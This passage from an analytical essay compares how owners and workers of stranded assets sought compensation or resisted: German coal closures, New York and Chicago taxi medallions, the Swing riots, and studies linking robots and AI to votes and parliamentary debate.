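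PowerShift subtracts Ember's estimate of LEAG's lost profits (€189 million) and extra mine costs (€35 million) from the €1.75 billion, and suggests that the waiver explains much of the remaining €1.5 billion. This is a guess about an unexplained sum. The premiers' influence could also explain some of it, and Ember's estimate was at the low end. The ministry's words establish that the waiver had a price, but nobody outside the negotiations knows what it was.

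The treaty gave the owners of power stations a bargaining tool that workers didn't have, because investors can threaten to sue over lost investments in a tribunal where miners can't bring claims for lost careers.

### What the European Commission approved

The European Commission, which generally must approve government aid to companies, opened an investigation in March 2021. It doubted Germany's assumption that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, and it doubted that the forecasts took account of rising permit prices.

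RWE and the government renegotiated in October 2022. RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money, and in return could run two older ones for another 15 months while power was expensive. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) describes a new calculation that Germany also submitted. It covered only plants closing by March 2025 and counted no profits after 2026, so it did not depend on guesses about the 2040s. The forgone profits of eight units were worth about €2.2 billion in present value, while RWE's €2.6 billion, spread over ten years, was worth €1.7 billion. The European Commission approved the payment in December 2023.

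LEAG's approval took until November 2025 and came with conditions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the compensation first covers the fixed costs of closing early, including extra mine restoration and payments to workers whose pensions or new wages fall short of their old pay. LEAG's forgone profits will be calculated by formula as each plant closes, between 2028 and 2038. The €1.75 billion is now a maximum, and LEAG should get less if high permit prices make the plants unprofitable before they close.

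This is close to what Matthes and colleagues had recommended. It also means some of the money described as compensation for a company goes to its workers. Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures* reports that the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, welcomed the decision. She had sat on the coal commission as head of the association of municipal utilities.

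### Votes in coal areas

Spain offers better evidence on whether a deal with miners can change votes. In October 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the remaining coal mines. The agreement included early retirement for older miners, retraining, and about €250 million for mining areas. European rules were about to end subsidies for unprofitable mines, so many would have closed anyway.

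Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (2023), compared election results in coal-mining municipalities with those in similar municipalities before and after the agreement. They found that the agreement was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points for the Socialists in 2019. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the similar municipalities from the change in the mining ones. For example, if the Socialists' share rose from 30% to 37% in mining municipalities and from 30% to 35% in the others, the estimated effect would be 2 points.

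The comparison removes national swings, but it is valid only if mining towns would otherwise have followed the same path as the others. It can't show whether miners or their neighbours changed their votes. The agreement combined closures, money and negotiation, so the estimate can't show which of these mattered, and it doesn't mean that closing mines is popular. It does suggest that a government can close an industry without losing votes there if the people affected have helped to negotiate the terms. Spain had only a few thousand coal workers left by then, which made a generous deal affordable.

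In the United States, by contrast, Alexander Gazmararian's *Sources of Partisan Change* finds that the fall in demand for coal moved voters in coal areas towards Republican presidential candidates. Demand fell when hydraulic fracturing made natural gas cheap in the late 2000s and power companies switched away from coal. Gazmararian also uses difference-in-differences, comparing coal areas with other places before and after the change. Cheap gas is useful for this kind of study because local politics in coal counties didn't cause it.

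The design can support the claim that the shock changed votes if voting trends in coal areas weren't already diverging from those elsewhere. Earlier divergence is a serious concern in Appalachia, where Democrats had been losing ground for other reasons, such as guns, religion and race. The reason voters responded to the shock is harder to establish. Gazmararian emphasises the parties' positions on environmental regulation. Voters could blame Democrats for rules on coal plants, but no candidate was identified with cheap gas.

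Neither study directly tests the effect of compensation. The two countries differed in their parties, unions and welfare systems as well as in how they treated miners, and only one of the two shocks was a government decision.

### American owners and cheaper gas

Coal generated about half of American electricity in 2005 and about 16% in 2023. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2020) attributed 92% of the fall in coal production between 2008 and 2016 to the declining price of gas relative to coal, and 6% to environmental regulation. No law required American owners to close their coal plants, so they had no compensation for closure to negotiate, and some asked the government to keep them in business.

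In 2018 FirstEnergy Solutions, a power company about to file for bankruptcy, asked the federal government for an emergency order to support its coal and nuclear plants, but didn't get one. The next year Ohio passed a law that made electricity customers subsidise two nuclear plants and two old coal plants. The parent company, FirstEnergy, later admitted to paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, who went to prison for his part. The bribery mainly concerned the nuclear plants, whose subsidy Ohio repealed in 2021. The coal subsidy lasted until 2025.

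Other owners had stopped fighting closures by the time the federal government intervened to keep coal plants open. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy to keep its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan open, eight days before it was due to close. The company hadn't asked for the order and had already arranged replacement power. Emergency orders last up to 90 days, and the department issued new ones in August and November, keeping the plant open into 2026. By the end of September the extra cost had reached about $80 million, which customers across the region have to cover. In December the department issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

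The department says that the plants are needed to prevent power shortages. Critics reply that grid operators had already planned for the closures. Some owners objected to the cost, so the orders can't be explained simply as a favour to them. Coal miners, suppliers and politicians from coal states also gain when a plant stays open. An executive order of April 2025 also cited the electricity that AI data centres would need as a reason to support coal, so a technology that strands some people's assets can increase the need for other people's.

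German hard coal mining is a similar case. Cheaper imports had made it uncompetitive by the 1960s, and the government began subsidising it in 1974. The federal government spent around €40 billion on subsidies from 1998 to 2018 alone. Employment still fell from more than 600,000 in the 1950s to 4,900 at the end, so protection slowed the decline without stopping it, as Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model predicts. *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* argues that a faster exit would have cost much less and made room for new industries. But a slow decline could let a miner aged 50 in 1974 keep his job until retirement.

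When a government closes an industry, it has to set a date and defend its decision in court, and the owners can ask to be paid for cooperating. Most losses from AI come instead from cheaper competitors, who don't need the owners' consent. A translator who loses work to software has no closure to negotiate, so the more obvious demands are a restriction on AI or a subsidy for human work. A taxi owner may be in between, because driverless cars usually need permission to operate, though not from taxi owners.

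## Case record: taxi medallions after ride-hailing

Taxi owners had already faced a similar threat when Uber and Lyft began selling rides through phone apps in the early 2010s. Those with the most to lose owned medallions, the licences that let a car work as a taxi in New York, Chicago and some other American cities. A medallion is the closest real example of the hypothetical $1 million licence in the first section, and its owners had dealt with city officials for decades. They resisted, as the theory predicts, but lost. A New York medallion that cost more than $1 million in 2014 now sells for about $100,000.

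### How a permit became an asset

New York had at least 16,900 taxis in the 1930s, and the city's aldermen blamed them for low earnings and crowded streets. The Haas Act of 1937 let existing holders keep their licences for an annual fee and capped the total at 13,595, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up after the crash in prices. The licences can't have been worth much at first, because owners let about 1,800 of them expire, leaving only 11,787 active by the 1940s.

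The number of medallions then stayed the same for half a century, and owners could sell theirs to any buyer the city approved. Mayor Ed Koch tried to issue more in 1985 and failed. From 1996 to 2014 the city held 21 auctions and sold 1,850 new medallions, which were valuable because the city had limited their number. Buyers paid the market price for a privilege that the first holders had received almost free, an example of Tullock's transitional gains trap.

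The cap protected only part of the trade. From the 1960s taxis could answer radio calls as well as street hails, and some drivers refused street passengers, sometimes out of prejudice. By 1987 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission had made taxis remove their radios and serve only street hails. Other car services took bookings under a separate type of licence, which the city didn't cap. Medallion owners therefore had a monopoly only on street hails, which was worth a great deal as long as booking a car was slower.

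### What credit did to the price

Suppose a medallion brings in $40,000 a year after the driver's pay and all other costs. At 4% interest, that income can cover the payments on an interest-only loan of $1 million, but on a loan of only about $544,000 if the buyer must also repay the principal over 20 years. The interest-only borrower still owes the full $1 million ten years later and needs a new loan when the old one falls due. Refinancing is easy while prices rise, and each record price helps to justify the next loan. The New York Sun's *Taxi Medallions Fetch a Record $600,000 Each* reported one such record some years before Uber existed, based on news from Medallion Financial, which had lent the buyer the money.

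In November 2013, New York City auctioned medallions for wheelchair-accessible cabs, and one pair sold for $2.5 million (Fox News, *Pair of New York City taxi medallions sells for $2.5 million*). The prices below come from the New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* (2020), Daus's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*, Marblegate Capital Corporation's *Form 10-K* for 2025, and Nessen and Khalifeh's *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026).

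| Date | Price | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $1.16 million | Average for company-owned, wheelchair-accessible medallions |
| November 2019 | $164,518 | Average for all medallions |
| May 2021 | $79,106 | Average, the low point |
| May 2022 | $137,330 | Average |
| 2024 | $104,423 | Average, leaving out foreclosures and estate sales |
| 2025 | $106,860 | Same |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 | Typical recent sale |

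The table slightly overstates the fall because its first figure is for an expensive type of medallion, but the fall was close to 90% on any measure. *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reports that Jon Gray, the president of the investment company Blackstone, used medallions to illustrate what AI might do to many businesses. He said they had gained roughly 10% a year for 66 years, then lost more than 80% of their value within a few years.

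### Who lost

Owner-drivers fared worst. They drove their own cabs and often owned nothing else of value except a home. The drivers' union estimated in 2020 that about 3,000 of them owed more than their medallions were worth. Their average debt was about $600,000, according to iNFOnews' *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*.

Many fleet owners also defaulted. They leased their cabs to other people and held many medallions, but this did not protect them when all medallions lost value at once. At the end of 2025, Marblegate Capital Corporation, the largest medallion lender, had $168.6 million of loans outside the city's relief programme, or about $348,000 for each medallion securing them. Many of these loans were to large owners, and nearly all were in default.

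Several credit unions that had specialised in medallion loans became insolvent. Marblegate bought bad loans in bulk at a deep discount and says it has typically made money on them, however they were resolved. It came to own 2,147 medallions, almost one in six, by taking them from borrowers who couldn't pay.

Most yellow cab drivers lease their cabs, so they lost income rather than a medallion. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that they now earn $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax. It also reports that their weekly lease payments have risen by 32% since 2022, so the collapse in medallion prices evidently did not make cabs cheap to lease.

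### Why the owners couldn't keep ride-hailing out

Uber hardly needed to break New York's cap on taxi medallions, because it used the licence for pre-booked cars and phones made booking almost as quick as hailing. At the end of 2025 the city had 13,589 taxis and 82,225 vehicles affiliated with Uber and Lyft, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Chicago had no rules specific to ride-hailing until 2014. By the time officials in either city considered limits, many residents used the service every week and would notice if it got worse.

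Riders are the kind of scattered winners who almost never prevail in the lobbying contest described earlier, but Uber organised them. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing in July 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders long waits or no cars, and urged them to write to city hall. The mayor dropped the plan within days. The city didn't pause most new licences for ride-hailing cars until August 2018, when tens of thousands of these cars were already on the road.

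Taxi owners also had no power to enforce the rules, so they depended on inspectors. In 2020 the Taxi Medallion Task Force was still asking for more inspectors to stop illegal pick-ups at the airports.

People in the taxi industry also had different interests. A single city licence lets its holder drive either a taxi or an Uber, so a driver who leased could switch to Uber. At the start of 2024, owners had 4,298 medallions in storage. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, the drivers' union, represents both taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so it could hardly demand that the city abolish ride-hailing jobs. Its director sat on the task force with a fleet owner and credit union executives, and the group's recommendations dealt with debt, lending and better taxi apps. Last October the union joined Uber and Marblegate in asking the state to spend a 50-cent taxi surcharge, worth about $24 million a year,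 on drivers' health care.

### Chicago: competition without compensation

Chicago's taxi companies, joined by businesses that lent to them and insured them, sued the city for letting Uber operate. They argued that the city had taken their property without paying for it and had treated them unequally by regulating Uber more lightly. Ride-hailing drivers joined the case on the city's side.

In *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected every claim. Judge Posner (2016) accepted that a medallion is property and that a claim would have merit if the city had confiscated it. But the city had only exposed medallion owners to competitors, and property "does not include a right to be free from competition". If it did, Posner wrote, "Obsolescence would equal entitlement". A licence to run a coffee shop, for example, doesn't let its owner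 stop a tea shop from opening.

The best reply is that no city keeps coffee licences scarce and sells them for hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Chicago had reserved the right to issue more medallions, and the companies didn't challenge that right, so the city could dilute the value of what they had bought at any time. Boyd made much the same point about the utilities' contracts.

Posner judged the claim of unequal treatment by asking only whether the different rules were arbitrary. People who hail a cab can't check the driver or agree a price beforehand, so it makes sense for the city to screen drivers and fix fares. Uber's customers see a name, a picture and a rating first, and have a contract with the company. This reasoning is weaker for taxis booked by phone, which also had to charge the fixed fare and so couldn't compete on price. But Posner's standard didn't require the rules to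 suit every case. He compared them to requiring licences for dogs but not for cats, which is lawful even though some cats bite.

inversecondemnation (2016), a blog on property law, saw some merit in both sides. Judges elsewhere have mostly agreed with Posner. According to *Distressed Drivers*, an article in a Columbia law review, owners also failed with such claims in New York's state courts and in the federal appeals court that covers New York.

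### New York: relief from debt

New York's owner-drivers had no better legal claim than Chicago's, but they still got help. In March 2021 the city offered grants of up to $20,000 to use in negotiations with lenders. In a letter published by the New York State Senate, 60 elected officials objected that someone with the average debt of $550,000 might still owe $330,000 and pay $2,000 a month. The union wanted the city to guarantee the loans, so that lenders would accept much larger write-downs. That autumn its members camped outside city hall and held a two-week hunger strike.

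The strike ended on 3 November 2021 with an agreement between the city, the union and Marblegate. *Mayor de Blasio, Senator Schumer, New York Taxi Workers Alliance, and Marblegate* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2021) sets out the terms. Marblegate would cut each loan to $200,000, the city would pay off $30,000, and the owner would repay the remaining $170,000 over 20 years at 5%, or $1,122 a month. By the time the programme opened in 2022, the terms had changed to 25 years at 7.3%, or $1,234 a month. The monthly payment rose by only $112, but the total the owner repays over the life of the loan rose from about $269,000 to about $370,000.

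By the end of 2024 the programme had written off $473 million for 2,042 owners, or about $232,000 each, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*. Lenders would never have collected much of this money. A medallion worth $137,330, for example, could not cover a $550,000 loan, and Marblegate had paid far less than face value for its share of the loans. Under the programme, a lender received $30,000 in cash and a new $170,000 loan backed by city money, and gave up the right to pursue the owner's house and savings. Some lenders refused to take part because they thought that right was worth more, the commission's chair, David Do, told the city council in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program* (2025). New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) reported that these refusals left hundreds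 of drivers in debt.

The city has committed $115 million, of which $65 million went to grants and $50 million to a reserve fund that pays lenders when owners don't. This arrangement is legally weaker than a guarantee, although officials call it one. Marblegate Capital Corporation warns its shareholders that the city has no obligation to repay the loans. If the fund falls below half a year's payments, the city only has to seek more money for it.

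The programme is better understood as a way out of debt for owners than as a rescue of the medallion. An owner with a $170,000 loan on a medallion worth about $105,000 is $65,000 better off handing it back, and can now do so without risking a home. At the end of 2025, 31.4% of Marblegate's loans in the programme, by value, were in default, and the fund had fallen to $30.2 million. Do said the city had always expected some owners to walk away.

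It reached only people who still had a medallion, owned no more than six and had a willing lender. Drivers who leased and owners who had already lost everything got nothing from it.

This success came seven years after prices peaked, when most owner-drivers had no money left for lobbying. It therefore fits the exception to the earlier prediction about timing, which covers groups whose influence comes from votes or protest. Zohran Mamdani, who joined the hunger strike as a state legislator, is now mayor. His latest move on drivers' behalf was to nominate three worker advocates (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026).

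### Stranded by Uber or ruined by lenders?

The people involved have never agreed on the cause. Windels Marx's *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report!* (2020) quotes Matthew Daus, a former head of the taxi commission, blaming Uber's growth. The union blamed what it called a predatory lending scandal, and the city's elected comptroller made essentially the same argument in *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* (2020).

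The complaints about lending were well founded. The task force had to recommend that lenders check whether borrowers could repay, and that the law ban confessions of judgment, in which borrowers agree in advance to lose any lawsuit over the debt. The ban evidently didn't apply to medallion loans, because 110 of the 128 loans that brokers arranged for medallion sales in 2024 still included a confession, although none was interest-only.

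But competition alone could have destroyed most of the medallion's value. Average daily fares per taxi fell by 52% between September 2013 and September 2019. Suppose a taxi takes in $160,000 a year and costs $120,000 to run, including the driver's pay, which leaves $40,000 for the medallion. If fares fall by 20% and costs stay the same, $8,000 is left, and the medallion loses 80% of its value. Costs fall somewhat when a cab makes fewer trips, but fares fell by so much more than 20% that the medallion could still have lost most of its value. The bursting of a credit bubble alone would have lowered medallion prices, but it wouldn't have halved what passengers spent in taxis.

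Lending pushed medallion prices above what cautious buyers would have paid, so part of the fall from the peak was a correction that would have come eventually. Stranding still caused most of the loss in value, but the bankruptcies were mostly due to debt. An owner who bought for $600,000 in cash lost about $500,000 and kept their house, while an owner who borrowed the same amount could lose their house as well.

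Blaming lenders was also politically useful. It put the fault on someone other than Uber, which millions of voters liked, and the remedy didn't require anyone to stop using it. The city was partly to blame too. By Daus's count, it took more than $409 million from the 2013 and 2014 auctions, and its whole relief programme has cost little more than a quarter of that.

### Australia and Quebec: buying the licences out

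Australian states and Quebec went further than either American city and ended the old licences, and they paid every holder something.

| Place | What happened to the licence | Payment to holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | City kept it and admitted competitors | None ordered by the court |
| New York | City kept it and admitted competitors | Debt relief for some owners, with $115 million of city money |
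| Victoria | State abolished it in 2017 | A$100,000 for the first licence, A$50,000 each for up to three more |
| New South Wales | State removed the cap in 2023 | A$150,000 for a Sydney licence, after A$20,000 each for up to two in 2016 |
| Quebec | Province abolished it in 2019 | About C$800 million in total |

Melbourne licences sold for close to A$500,000 at their peak, so a Victorian with one licence recovered about a fifth of that. Both Australian states funded the compensation with a levy of about A$1 a trip, which ride-hailing passengers also pay. Like California's charge on electricity bills, the levy kept the cost out of the general budget. It is easy to collect when a few companies handle most of the trips.

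Many holders thought the payments too small and went to court. In Australia they sued Uber instead of the government. More than 8,000 taxi and hire-car owners, operators and drivers alleged that Uber had launched a service it knew was illegal and had deliberately harmed them by breaking the law. Uber settled in March 2024 for A$271.8 million, about A$34,000 per person before legal costs, so no court ruled on the claim. The claim relied on a right not to be harmed by a competitor's unlawful conduct, not on any right to a monopoly.

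In Quebec, a Superior Court judge ruled in 2024 that abolishing taxi permits had expropriated their owners, and ordered the province to pay nearly C$144 million in additional compensation. The ruling came from a trial court applying Quebec's civil code, so it has no legal authority in Chicago. It is still compatible with Posner's ruling, because he had distinguished confiscating a medallion from letting others compete with it, and Quebec had eliminated the permit itself.

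### What this means for a professional licence

A state could open legal advice to AI the way Chicago opened its taxi market to ride-hailing, by leaving every lawyer's licence in place and allowing AI companies to sell advice as well. Lawyers have a right to a fair hearing before the state takes away their licences, but on Posner's reasoning they would have no claim to compensation for new competition. Even repealing the licensing law might not give them a claim. Posner quoted an earlier ruling that, if legislatures could never withdraw a legal privilege without paying, statutes would be "ratchets". Lawyers would also find it harder than taxi owners to prove their losses, because nobody can buy or sell a law licence.

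Lawyers' monopoly is harder to get around than the medallion owners' was. New York's cap covered only one way of finding a car, so ride-hailing companies could avoid it. Most American states reserve the practice of law itself for lawyers, so a company usually can't escape the rule by changing how it delivers the service. But that protection belongs to the state. Posner endorsed another court's observation that someone who drives a taxi without a medallion breaks the city's rules but doesn't violate the medallion owners' property rights. Lawyers who want to keep AI out likewise need officials willing to enforce the rules before clients get used to the alternative.

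## Observational studies: riots, votes and parliamentary debate on automation

Unlike utilities, coal companies and taxi owners, English farm labourers in 1830 had little chance of lobbying officials or going to court, and almost none could vote. Many rioted when machines replaced their winter work.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, could provide up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties. The Swing riots were named after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on threatening letters to farmers. There were more than 3,000 incidents by 1832, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines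 in the second half of 1830 alone.

Historians have also blamed bad weather, a poor harvest, the loss of common land and a strained system of poor relief for the riots. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines (*Rage against the Machines*, 2020). They added machines described in official farming surveys and compared the locations of the machines with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

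That comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided machines where they feared trouble, or overstate it if machines were more common in places that were restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil had no clear relationship with unrest.

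This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the differences in machine numbers that soil can account for. With other characteristics held constant, parishes with all heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, each recorded machine caused 0.218 / 0.034 = 6.4 riots.

The figure is too high because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the newspapers recorded about 11% of all machines, each recorded machine represents about nine, and the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine. Even this would be too high if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riot in 1830 for some other reason, such as relying more on labourers hired by the day.

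Threshing by hand took little training, so the labourers were defending their only winter work rather than a rare skill. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method isn't precise enough to use on half the sample. The comparisons fit the prediction that resistance is strongest where an asset is specific, since a labourer who could earn nearly as much in a nearby town had less to lose.

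The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. It is uncertain whether the riots slowed the adoption of machines. According to the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier working paper from the same project, patenting and the adoption of new technology both slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article doesn't repeat this finding.

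### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers lost their trade and got even less for their protests. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) describes work by the economic historian Robert Allen, who compared weavers' pay with pay in trades that machines had not affected and found that the spread of the power loom reduced weavers to bare subsistence. In Northamptonshire, where the local cloth industry couldn't compete with factories, former weavers crowded into farm work for decades, at much lower wages than weaving had once paid.

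The weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament for a legal minimum wage. A committee of the House of Commons took up their case in 1834 and 1835, but the Commons rejected the bill that followed. A royal commission that reported in 1841 also advised against regulating wages.

The weavers' failure shows that even a large loss has little political effect when the people who suffer it lack political resources. Weavers were numerous, but they worked at home, mostly couldn't vote, and by the 1830s had no money for a campaign. Weaving was also easy to learn, so any rise in pay would have attracted more weavers. Overcrowding had already begun to lower their pay before power looms were common, so machines don't explain the whole loss. The government considered machinery essential to British trade. It had sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites in 1811–13, a larger force than Wellington took to the Peninsular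 War in 1808.

Frey and colleagues wonder whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote. Their study and a similar one of Western Europe examine how people voted when industrial robots arrived.

### How researchers connect robots to votes

Nobody records which voters have lost work to robots, so researchers estimate how exposed each place is. They multiply each industry's share of local workers by the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry, then add up the results. For example, if car-making adds 15 robots per thousand workers nationally and no other industry adds any, a town with 20% of its workers in car-making has an exposure of 3, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.3.

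A link between exposure and votes could still have another cause. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and good times also affect elections. A strong local union might encourage firms to automate and also influence how people vote. To deal with this, researchers replace a country's own robot purchases with purchases by the same industries abroad. French carmakers respond to the same improvements in technology as German carmakers, but they don't buy robots because of politics in a German town. Researchers also use employment figures from before robots spread, which don't reflect the jobs robots later eliminated.

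The method can still give misleading results if something else affected the same industries in every country at the same time. Competition from China is the obvious candidate, and both studies test whether it explains their results.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) applied this method to 83 elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, which is large compared with its average share of 5.7%.

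Anelli and colleagues also estimated exposure for individuals, which is harder because people change jobs. A car worker who loses his job to a robot and becomes a janitor would seem barely exposed if judged by his current occupation, although he is exactly the kind of person they wanted to identify. They therefore used data from the early 1990s to predict what job someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread.

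Suppose a man without a degree has a 40% chance of an assembly job with an automation risk of 0.9, and a 60% chance of other work with a risk of 0.5. His vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the number of robots in his country rises by 10% before an election, his exposure is 0.66 × 0.10 = 0.066.

The later version of the study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. A summary from Bocconi University, where the three work, reports that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than voters at the 25th, in a sample where average support was about 5%.

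The individual measure has a serious weakness because, within one country and election, people differ in exposure only by age, sex, education and region. Less educated people may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and the main individual estimate in the 2019 version doesn't hold education constant. When Anelli and colleagues added controls for occupation and social values, such as attitudes to gay rights, the estimate fell by about a quarter but remained clear. More reassuringly, a separate analysis that used regional exposure and controlled for education found an increase of about 1.4 points for each standard deviation.

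A different problem with regional results is that automation can change who works in a region as well as how people vote. *How technological change affects regional voting patterns* (Schöll and Kurer, 2024) found that in German regions that adopted more robots or information technology, growth in service jobs and non-routine office work more than made up for the manufacturing and routine jobs lost. A region's vote can therefore shift because it has more software developers and fewer machinists, even if nobody changes their mind.

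Automation is also only one cause of the radical right's rise. Bekhtiar (2025) estimates that the decline of manufacturing explains about a third of the far right's gains in Austria between 1995 and 2019, with trade and automation contributing about equally. If those two account for the whole decline, automation explains about a sixth of the gains.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey and colleagues compared Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 3,108 American counties in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012. Trump gained more where exposure to robots had risen more. In their preferred estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung about 0.9 percentage points further towards the Republicans than a county at the 25th. A simpler estimate with the same controls gives a difference of about 0.4 points.

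The preferred estimate uses employment patterns from 1980 but relies on robot purchases by American industries. European purchases should provide a better test because they are less likely to reflect American conditions. But when Frey and colleagues used them to compare counties within the same state, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish the effect from zero.

They also calculated that if the increase in exposure to robots before the election had been 95% smaller, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260. Her margin in Pennsylvania would have been 0.01 percentage points.

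This result depends heavily on how close the election was. Trump won each of the three states by less than 0.8 points, so any influence of about a point could be said to have decided the election. The calculation also assumes that differences between counties show what would have happened nationally. With fewer robots everywhere, the candidates might have campaigned on different issues, and the national economy would have been different.

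### What a vote reveals about motives

A vote for Trump is much harder to interpret as opposition to technology than the Swing riots, in which rioters often broke the machines they opposed. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that Trump barely mentioned technology and never promised to stop it. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, and few of his voters would have taken this as a promise to restrict robots. The study of voting in American coal areas had the same difficulty.

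In Western Europe, exposure to robots moved voters away from the pro-trade left and the economically liberal right, and towards the protectionist right. The protectionist left made no clear gain, although workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues offer several explanations. Governments had less room to spend, especially after the financial crisis, so promises to compensate those who lost out had become less believable. Mainstream parties had also converged on economic policy, which weakened the tie between social democrats and the working class. Radical-right parties offered a broad promise of protection and a return to an older way of life. Some voters may also have turned their anger on immigrants. In one experiment, participants choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was general restructuring.

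Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the three researchers suspect part of the reason is the decline of labour unions, which once connected factory workers with left-wing parties. The team was still collecting data to test this hypothesis.

There is good evidence that automation losses affect votes, at least in Western Europe. This doesn't show that the losers want less automation, because a party's platform combines many policies and researchers observe only the vote.

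### Why AI may have different effects

Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers without degrees, and harmed men more than women. But AI can do much of the work of translators, programmers and office clerks, as the earlier comparison of occupations showed. The robot counts used in both voting studies also exclude software.

Educated workers may react differently from other workers to the same loss. In Anelli and colleagues' data, teachers, social workers and similar professionals were less likely to support the radical right than any other occupational group, even at the same level of exposure to automation. Such voters might turn to green or left-wing parties, or they might rely on a professional association and not change their vote. Clerks and lawyers might also react differently from each other.

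New technology also affects the votes of people who gain from it. Anelli and colleagues cite research finding that computers made educated workers in Britain's technology-heavy industries more likely to vote Conservative. If AI raises the pay of some professionals and lowers that of others, the effects on voting could partly cancel out in national results.

The robot studies also end in 2016, when few people had used a modern AI system. The best evidence on how parties have responded since then comes from what their members say in parliament.

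### A million and a half parliamentary speeches

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Kenya and Chile. The parliaments are not a random sample, because the researchers chose ones whose official records they could split into individual speeches.

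They searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each candidate and identified 5,317 that connected the technology with work. It recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and assigned up to two proposed responses from four categories:

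- **Enablement** covers investment, infrastructure and help for firms or public bodies that adopt AI.
- **Restriction** covers bans, moratoria, taxes on automation, safeguards, and a say for workers in how employers use AI.
- **Training** covers reskilling, education and lifelong learning.
- **Compensation** covers income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income.

The model wasn't given the speaker's party or the hypotheses. On 538 speeches, its labels matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. Agreement on the proposed responses was 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and the score for responses was still 0.828.

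Enablement made up 55.2% of all the responses mentioned, restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Coding errors could have reversed the order of restriction and training, but they are unlikely to explain the much wider gaps between these two and the other categories. The share of speeches that discussed AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that linked it to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore grew from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%, which is still a small share.

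Only some of the proposed restrictions would protect jobs. Chueri and Törnberg sorted the restrictions by topic, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. The largest share, 36.1%, concerned copyright and protection for creative work and the media. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2%, or about 6% of all proposed responses, and rules on surveillance and algorithmic management made up 13.0%. The prominence of copyright resembles the earlier prediction about compensation, since copyright, unlike most skills, is a recognised form of property with organised owners.

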